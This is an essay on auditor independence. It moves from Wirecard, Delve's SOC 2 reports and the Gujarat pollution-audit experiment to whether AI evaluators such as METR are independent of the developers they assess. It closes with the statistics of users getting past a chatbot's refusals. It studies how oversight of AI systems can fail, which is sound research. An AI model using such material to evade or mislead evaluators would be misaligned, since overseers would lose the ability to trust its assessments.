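Short sellers had doubted Wirecard for years. In February 2016 an anonymous group called Zatarra accused the company of corruption and money laundering. The shares fell sharply and then recovered, and Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, investigated Zatarra for market manipulation. Fraser Perring, one of the people behind Zatarra, later co-founded Viceroy, which declared AMD's shares worthless in 2018. Perring was right that Wirecard had serious problems but very wrong about AMD, so investors could not have judged either report by his record alone.

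Short sellers who were right too early could also lose money. Wirecard's shares rose from about €40 in early 2016 to more than €190 in September 2018, when the company joined Germany's main share index. A trader who had shorted them at €40 and held on was by then losing about €150 a share, far more than the €40 a total collapse would earn.

Dan McCrum, a Financial Times reporter, had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. On 30 January 2019 the newspaper reported suspicions of forgery at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the company's shares plunged. On 18 February BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, arguing that the attacks on the shares threatened confidence in the market. It had never before imposed such a ban to protect a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, his colleague Stefania Palma and several short sellers, alleging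 market manipulation.

BaFin had some reason to be suspicious. Traders had built up short positions before some of the articles, and one of them might have been tipped off. A law firm hired by the newspaper to investigate found no evidence that the paper's journalists had colluded with short sellers. A proven leak would have shown only that somebody had traded improperly, and Wirecard's accounts would still have been false. BaFin did ask the private body that then reviewed German companies' accounts to examine Wirecard's, and that body assigned one employee to the review.

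Many investors took the ban as a sign that the authorities believed Wirecard, and the shares rose when BaFin announced it. By that autumn the company had raised €900 million in a deal arranged by the Japanese investment group SoftBank and another €500 million by selling bonds. Some of those investors might have invested anyway, but BaFin had given them a reason to feel safe without establishing whether the profits were real. It had also shown other potential witnesses that coming forward could lead to a criminal complaint.

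In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented customers and profits. Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate. In April 2020, days before KPMG reported, Wirecard told investors that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. But KPMG reported that it could not tell whether most of the disputed income was real, because it had not received the records it needed. An AI developer could mislead people in the same way by announcing that an evaluator had found no evidence of a dangerous ability, when the evaluator had hardly been able to test for it.

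In June 2020 EY refused to approve Wirecard's accounts after trying to confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in two Philippine banks. Both banks said the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer, and the Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country. On 22 June Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later, and in September prosecutors dropped their investigation of the two journalists.

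BaFin looked harder at who might gain from the accusation against Wirecard than at whether it was true. A regulator in the same position could give the suspicious trading to one team and the accusation to another, so that doubts about the accuser don't delay investigating the accusation. In that case, the second team could have started by writing to Wirecard's banks. For an accusation about an AI system, it could start by having someone with access to the system repeat the disputed test.

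Short sellers who still held their positions in June made large profits. EY lost large German clients, including Commerzbank. It survived, partly because the firm itself, unlike Andersen, never faced criminal charges. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses. Trust in BaFin fell too. Its president lost his job, and BaFin reported one of its own employees to prosecutors for suspected insider trading in securities linked to Wirecard.

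### Delve's security reports

Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report before trusting it with their data. In the report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on whether the company's security measures exist and work. Delve sold software that promised to get companies through this process in days instead of months. It offered customers a network of audit firms but was not an auditor itself. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

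In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft reports had been open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that human error had exposed the file but denied the accusation of fraud and assured customers that their audit reports were valid. Several customers then compared notes and studied the leaked reports. In *Delve*, the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of drafting the auditors' conclusions itself and finding firms that would sign them.

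DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports for particular passages and found one sentence about scanning devices for threats in 493 of them. That became the most widely repeated figure, but Corporate Compliance Insights instead gives it as the number of nearly identical reports. The shared sentence alone proves little, since companies may well describe standard security measures in standard words.

Other evidence was much stronger. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had described the system to be examined. Meaningless text typed into the spreadsheet, such as "sdf", appeared in finished drafts. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside.

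The leak included 259 reports of the more demanding type, which cover security over a period of months. In all 259, the same word was missing from the sentence stating that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because there had been none. All 259 also reported no changes in important staff roles. Even if each company had only a 2 per cent chance of such a change during the period, the chance that none of them had one would be about one in 190, so it is far more likely that somebody copied the text.

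These were drafts, however, and an honest auditor could have replaced the ready-made conclusions. DeepDelver says the final reports were the same as the drafts apart from an added signature, but shows the comparison for only a few customers. Whether auditors changed the drafts is the most important point on which further evidence could still help Delve.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company conducts audits or issues reports. Delve said it gave auditors a draft and access to the evidence, and that independent, licensed auditors then tested the security measures and wrote the final opinions. It argued that similar wording was normal because companies follow the same standards, and that the ready-made board minutes were only templates for customers to edit. It also suggested that such attacks were to be expected in a competitive industry.

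Shared standards explain why many companies would list the same security measures, but not why the tests would have identical results or how anyone could write an opinion before seeing the evidence. Delve also said the auditors supplied its templates. If so, the auditors deserve more of the blame, but the reports are no more reliable.

Delve's later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more conciliatory. In it, Kaushik apologised to customers and said the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free new audits, and halting any automation that involved the auditors' work. It also moved its conversations with auditors into channels customers could read. These were sensible fixes for the weaknesses DeepDelver had described, though Delve still denied the central accusation.

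Kaushik also said that the accuser was a malicious attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. In December he had blamed the exposure on human error. Both accounts could be true if the attacker found a file that Delve had left open. But by complaining that someone had stolen its audit spreadsheet, Delve confirmed that the spreadsheet was real. Some of the records stolen from WADA were inaccurate, whereas Delve spoke of "fabricated claims" without identifying any forged report.

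The accuser also had a motive. By DeepDelver's own account, the author's company knowingly adopted untrue security policies and stayed quiet when Delve's software gave a potential customer false answers. The company therefore helped mislead the people who relied on its reports, and it had good reason to blame Delve. The admission adds less to the accuser's credibility than it normally would, because anonymity protected the author from most of the consequences. The leaked files are better evidence than DeepDelver's account because other people can search them.

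Some customers decided to leave Delve without waiting for an investigation. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive said Delve had been asked to leave because trust had broken down, while one of Delve's founders described the departure as "parting ways".

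Competitors gained from these departures, and some had sought business as soon as the spreadsheet leaked. DeepDelver complained about their sales emails and accused one particularly insistent competitor of much the same practices as Delve. No public evidence shows that a competitor organised the accusations against Delve. Even if one had, it could not have put identical text into hundreds of Delve's drafts.

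The distrust also spread to SOC 2 reports in general. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a compliance firm, claimed that the whole market was repeating Andersen's mistakes. A firm that sells more thorough work benefits if buyers distrust cheap reports, but about a month before DeepDelver's article, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had already warned that informed buyers would spot boilerplate reports and might reject them. Nobody seems to have measured how much business honest SOC 2 auditors lost.

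IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that passed these reports on may also be responsible for what they told their own customers. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but gives little detail. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the claims as allegations in May, and as of early December 2026 no court or regulator appears to have published a finding against Delve.

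### Why auditors please their clients

Enron and Wirecard chose and paid their auditors. Delve's customers could choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. In every case, the auditor had a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes the findings can hire a different auditor next time.

Concern for its reputation is supposed to stop an audit firm from going easy on a client. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001, and Enron's $52 million was just over half of one per cent of that, so it made no sense for the firm to risk everything for Enron. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on Enron, and losing it could have ruined him even if it barely affected the firm. The person signing an audit report can therefore have strong reasons to keep the client happy even when the firm would be better off protecting its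 reputation.

Delve's network may have created a stronger version of the same problem. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99 per cent of Delve's recent customers used one of two audit firms. If that is right, an auditor that rejected one customer's evidence risked losing hundreds of others that Delve might have sent. DeepDelver also says that a director of one of these firms offered two security certifications for less than $2,000 for both, which seems too little to pay for a proper inspection of a company's security.

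After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of listed American companies and limited the other services those auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested such a reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

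### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But hardly anyone checked their readings, and factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

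Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per plant | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
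| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

To check the old system, the researchers also had independent teams remeasure pollution at some of the plants that had stayed in it. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the independent teams found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the independent ones. The auditors had apparently made up readings that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low.

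Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, a fairly small difference compared with the usual spread of readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened plants that were slightly over the limit, but ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the plant's utilities, over 70 per cent of the time when a reading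 was more than ten times the limit.

The reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

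Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The bonus seems to have helped, because auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when it began. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. Two years was also too short to show whether the engineering colleges would eventually do favours for the auditors they checked. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

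### What carries over to AI

The experiment suggests that an AI evaluator's honesty depends heavily on who can hire, pay and fire it. Some AI evaluators refuse developers' money, but this only partly solves the problem because developers still control access. An evaluator with only four developers to study also has more to lose by offending one than Andersen, with its thousands of clients, had by offending Enron.

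Random rechecks look like the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat some of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, provided that the developer had kept that version and the evaluator had recorded its method. But evaluators of the most advanced models write few reports, which makes random rechecks less likely to catch one that falsifies its results. If a checker examines 20 per cent of reports, an evaluator that falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked, but the chance falls to 36 per cent if it falsifies only two. To raise that to 89 per cent, the checker would have to examine about two thirds of the reports.

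Random assignment would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all qualified to take the same measurements. The few AI evaluators with deep access to the leading companies have different skills, so a random draw could send a group that specialises in biological weapons to assess cyberattacks. A public body could keep lists of qualified evaluators for each kind of test and choose from those, which would at least stop developers from picking the most lenient.

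The accuracy bonus may not suit AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks should usually get similar results, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. But two honest evaluators may get very different results from the same model because one wrote better prompts or spent longer looking for weaknesses. If evaluators earned more by agreeing with a second team, they might stick to standard tests and avoid the unusual ones most likely to find something new. It would be safer to pay for complete records and for reporting results that others can reproduce.

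The factories' cleanup also depended on a regulator that could shut them down. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable power, so a more truthful report on a dangerous AI system might change nothing unless customers, insurers or investors acted on it.

Even in Gujarat, where plants could by law be closed for not filing an audit, about 30 per cent of the plants in the study filed none in a given year. The dirtiest plants under the old system seem to have been more likely not to file. Most deep evaluations of AI companies are voluntary, so better incentives for evaluators would do little about developers that never give them access.

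## Are AI evaluators independent enough to be believed?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Within a week, critics ranging from White House officials to newsletter writers had objected that METR, the evaluator he named, was too close to Anthropic to check it. Most of the facts behind their objections are right. Those facts are a good reason to be wary when METR gives Anthropic a reassuring report based on evidence readers can't see, but a much weaker reason to doubt METR when it finds fault.

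Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading developer host evaluators. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

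The critics want very different things. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. The political commentator Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) called for a congressional investigation and accused Anthropic of spreading panic that could let China win.

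Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, wants real government oversight and thinks embedded evaluators are a poor imitation of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell its shares. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies collective behaviour, objects to the donors and careers that connect evaluators with AI companies. None of the three has a known financial stake in whether evaluators are believed.

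### Friends and spouses

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this admission and argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside. The comparison is fair. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle American regulators' charges over two sets of audits. One EY partner had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and another was in a relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

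Some of Gyges's other examples are weaker. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and METR thanked him in some of its early work. These ties show how closely connected people in the field are, but being thanked in an old paper gives Karnofsky no influence over what METR publishes now.

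The most awkward tie is to OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR published its findings on 26 August, and the appointment was public by 9 September. Two weeks is not long to recruit a board member, so OpenAI may have approached Christiano while the investigation was still running. No public evidence shows when the talks began. METR could remove the doubt by publishing the date the investigator first heard of them.

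### Moving between companies and evaluators

An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, according to Curi. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's spring report, which assessed OpenAI among others. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

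AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are good at testing its models. This is a reasonable answer for people who have left a developer permanently, because they know which internal records exist and which questions the company would rather avoid. But they may be slow to find fault with their own past work, and they may still own shares, which a trading rule for evaluators should require them to declare.

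An evaluator who hopes to join the company has a simpler reason to please it. Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosures that an evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and one person can have a lot of influence in a team that small. Anthropic was about to list its shares, so a job offer might have been worth far more than a nonprofit salary.

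METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, since Bak-Coleman might never have learned of them otherwise. But it would have been safer to take the evaluator off the assessment once the talks began.

### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, because the organisations that fund METR depend on Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put into a foundation called Good Ventures. Bass concludes that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." By Bass's account, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

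METR does not take money from leading developers, and METR (2026) describes its latest evaluation of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as unpaid.

Gyges traces a longer and more plausible funding route from Anthropic's investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, once funded the research centre that METR grew out of. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme, previously funded by Coefficient Giving, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

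If a damaging METR report cut Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent, a $7.7 billion stake would lose $385 million, more than 38 times the RAND grant. The foundation would therefore have a strong financial reason to prefer a gentle report. It is much less clear how that preference would affect METR's staff, who would lose nothing directly if the shares fell. Nobody has produced evidence that a donor tried to influence a METR finding.

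*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that people in such a network can come to share assumptions without anyone giving an order. He asks readers how they would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. Moving shares into a charity doesn't remove the financial interest, because the charity has more to give away when the shares rise.

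The critics make opposite accusations. Gyges expects METR to be too weak to restrain Anthropic, while Bass thinks the whole network exaggerates the danger of AI to attract money and regulation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator protecting Anthropic would probably not have mentioned the threshold, though Bass could call the finding more alarmism.

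A better test for bias, which nobody appears to have tried, would be to remove the names from evidence about several developers and give it to a second team with no links to any of them. If METR had consistently judged Anthropic more favorably than the second team did, but not OpenAI or Google, Bass and Gyges would have a much stronger case.

Gyges also objects to the free tokens, or units of model use, that METR accepts from developers. They can be worth a lot, as the $600,000 theft from METR this spring showed. But giving METR tokens to test the donor's own model is more like letting an inspector into a building than like paying one. Tokens that METR uses for other research are closer to a gift, and METR could buy those itself. It could also publish the value of each kind separately.

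### Access that a developer can withdraw

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Amodei's promise, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can end it. Gyges argues that METR's staff know this and will hesitate to upset their hosts.

Anthropic's rights over METR's text varied this autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had engaged them before it published *An update on independent evaluators*, and they expected different terms in future.

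METR could at least disclose any redactions to its two November reports on AI research at Anthropic. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation, METR wrote a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it. An evaluator who knows that a harsh sentence could lead the company to block the whole report may leave it out of the first draft, and a statement that the company redacted nothing would still be true. The right to disclose redactions is an improvement because it lets readers see where evidence is missing, but it doesn't protect the evaluator from losing the next contract.

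For this reason, readers should treat METR's criticisms and its reassurances differently. When METR reports that a survey was too small or that a public statement left out the uncertainty, it risks its access to Anthropic, and readers can often check the point themselves. Concluding that the risk is low doesn't endanger that access, and most of the evidence for the conclusion may be redacted. METR may well be right in both cases, but readers have to rely much more on its independence when it reassures them.

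### Who may talk to an evaluator

An embedded evaluator also depends on what employees are willing to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

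The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can authorise someone to work with an evaluator and still object to a particular document or channel. Without seeing the messages and the rules that OpenAI applied, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were careless with secrets or OpenAI punished them for being too frank.

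Either way, an OpenAI employee who knows about an embarrassing test result now has a reason to hesitate before mentioning it to METR. The law may not help much. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list private evaluators. A developer could reassure its staff by publishing a rule on what they may tell an embedded evaluator without first asking a manager. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo does the opposite by having the company approve in advance whom Apollo may question in depth.

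### No power to compel

Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is the most misleading part of Amodei's proposal. A bank supervisor works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and belongs to an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. None of this is true of METR. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that supervisors send bankers to prison, since only courts can do that, but a bank can't get rid of its supervisor by ending a voluntary agreement.

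METR itself once made a similar point. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having claimed to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability" and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots". It has since gained far more access but no more authority.

Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 staff could keep track of a company with thousands. His guess that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff worked directly on evaluations now looks too low, since six of them have been in Anthropic's offices since October. For the November assessment, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. That is a reasonable basis for estimating how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but fifteen interviews could easily miss something a few employees wanted to hide.

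Amodei has since moved some way towards Gyges's position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on leading AI developers. A law could stop a developer from expelling an evaluator after a bad report, but it would achieve much less if the developer could still choose the evaluator.

### What AEF-1 requires

The accord that the White House and the leading developers reached on 29 September calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define independence, say who is qualified, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check for these omissions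 by reading the accord.

The nearest thing to a definition of independence is AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations, so its members wrote rules for their own work. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 has a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports, as METR did this spring.

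| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for | Bak-Coleman's objection | How far the text supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor could control the evaluator | Fully, for this rule |
| Equity | The evaluator discloses a stake that a competitor holds in it | Disclosure doesn't prevent control, and donors' stakes in AI companies can stay hidden | Largely |
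| Employment | Evaluation staff state whether they also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers | Fully, for this question |
| Disclosure | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | No specific question covers many family ties or friendships | Partly, because the general duty is broad |

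Bak-Coleman is right that the employment question is badly worded. METR could truthfully answer "No" while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, because the evaluator did not work there yet. Scientific journals also ask about the past, and *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The forum could fix the question by replacing "simultaneously work for" with a period of years and also asking about any talks about future work.

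His broader claim, that AEF-1 lets these conflicts through, is too strong. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should cover a pending job offer, and METR did disclose one. It should also cover Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case of an evaluator who gives his sister shares in an AI company before assessing it. But a general duty is less reliable than a direct question, because the people with the conflict help decide what is relevant. Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist for METR's spring report.

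Under METR's own stricter rule, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether an outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is sensible, but METR's staff are poorly placed to judge how outsiders would react. Gyges suggested hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly, and METR could ask that firm to apply the test.

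The gap in the rule on control matters because of Goodfire, one of the four evaluators that OpenAI took in this November. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, in a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, itself a large investor in Anthropic. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

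Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would not give Goodfire a reason to go easy on OpenAI. If anything, it would align Goodfire's interests with those of a rival, making its praise of OpenAI more believable than its criticism. OpenAI has more reason to worry than the public does, because an evaluator backed by a rival is seeing OpenAI's confidential work. But the investment was public, and OpenAI chose Goodfire anyway.

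The forum has since tightened its position. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's announcement, asks that no leading AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator. This covers competitors as well as the company being evaluated, but the letter doesn't specify whether a small investment counts as ownership. It also rules out other significant business with these companies and any payment that depends on the findings.

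The letter would still allow a flat fee for the evaluation itself. Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron did not depend on a favourable opinion either, but Andersen knew that an unhappy client could leave. The standard and the letter would both be stronger if they required evaluators to publish what share of their income and free computing came from each developer.

### What the remedies would cost

A cooling-off period would stop people from moving straight between a developer and its evaluator. American bank supervisors already have one. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the job can't work there for a year after leaving. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and a researcher who spent a year away from Anthropic's models would know less about the ones METR needs to test. Suppose ten people at METR were qualified to assess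 Anthropic, and six had worked there recently or had close friends there. A strict rule that excluded all six would leave four, fewer than METR has at Anthropic now. A ban on later jobs at developers could also put people off joining METR.

According to Bak-Coleman, the two main professional bodies for American heart specialists let someone with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. METR could likewise let a former Anthropic employee explain how the company's systems work and have colleagues draw the conclusions. This compromise would keep more expertise than excluding the former employee. Anyone discussing a job with Anthropic should leave the project.

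Pooled funding would sacrifice little expertise or access. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by refusing to pay. But the developers run the Frontier Model Forum, and might jointly prefer evaluators who didn't embarrass any of them. For METR, the change could even be a step backwards, because it would replace money from donors who own Anthropic shares with money from Anthropic. A levy set by law, paid to a body that developers don't control, would avoid this.

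Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator addresses the problem more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now choose their own. In Gujarat, assigning pollution auditors made them more honest, though only as part of a larger package of changes. The clearinghouse could assign evaluators with the wrong expertise, and developers could refuse them access unless the law required it. The clearinghouse would also need its own definition of independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on that question, so Europe may settle on a definition first.

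Accreditation has its own risk, because an official certificate makes a weak assessor more convincing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so this worry isn't confined to the forum's opponents.

Government evaluators don't need donors, and some can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But they answer to politicians, as CAISI does, and may still depend on developers for access, as AISI does. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

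Even embedded supervisors with legal powers can become too friendly with the firms they supervise. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding on how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court later threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds.

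The last remedy is to use several evaluators with opposed interests. The forum's letter asks developers to bring in more than one organisation and let them report where they disagree. A second evaluator from the same circle as the first helps much less than it appears to. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But if they have similar training, tools and friends, the second might miss 70 per cent of the problems that the first missed, and the chance that both fail rises to 21 per cent.

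Evaluators opposed to a developer have the most trouble getting access to it. In September Musk extended his peer-review idea to Chinese developers, but Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. No developer will readily show its training methods to a rival, and few would show them to a hostile critic.

A developer could make a smaller concession by letting one qualified critic read the redacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement. The critic would then publish only whether METR's public conclusions fairly reflected what METR had seen. Anthropic would reveal its secrets to just one more person, and confirmation from someone like Gyges would do more for METR's credibility than another disclosure form.

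## Which AI safety results are easy to discredit, and what makes them harder

Critics can discredit a sound result within hours, even when it comes from a completely independent evaluator. Claims that something rarely goes wrong are the easiest to attack, because a single failure looks like proof that the claim is false.

Suppose a model really does refuse 99.9 per cent of requests for help with a bomb, so that it fails once in 1,000 attempts on average. If r is the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

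1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.001 and n = 2,000, the chance is about 86 per cent. The table gives the chance for other rates and numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If users of a popular chatbot make 100,000 attempts to get past its safeguards, somebody will almost certainly have a genuine screenshot of a failure, even if the safeguards are excellent. The person who posts it may not know how many other people tried and got a refusal.

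Developers can also read too much into a test with no failures. A model that fails on average once in 100 attempts would still get through 300 attempts without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. A developer that sees no failures in 300 attempts can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives this limit approximately. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

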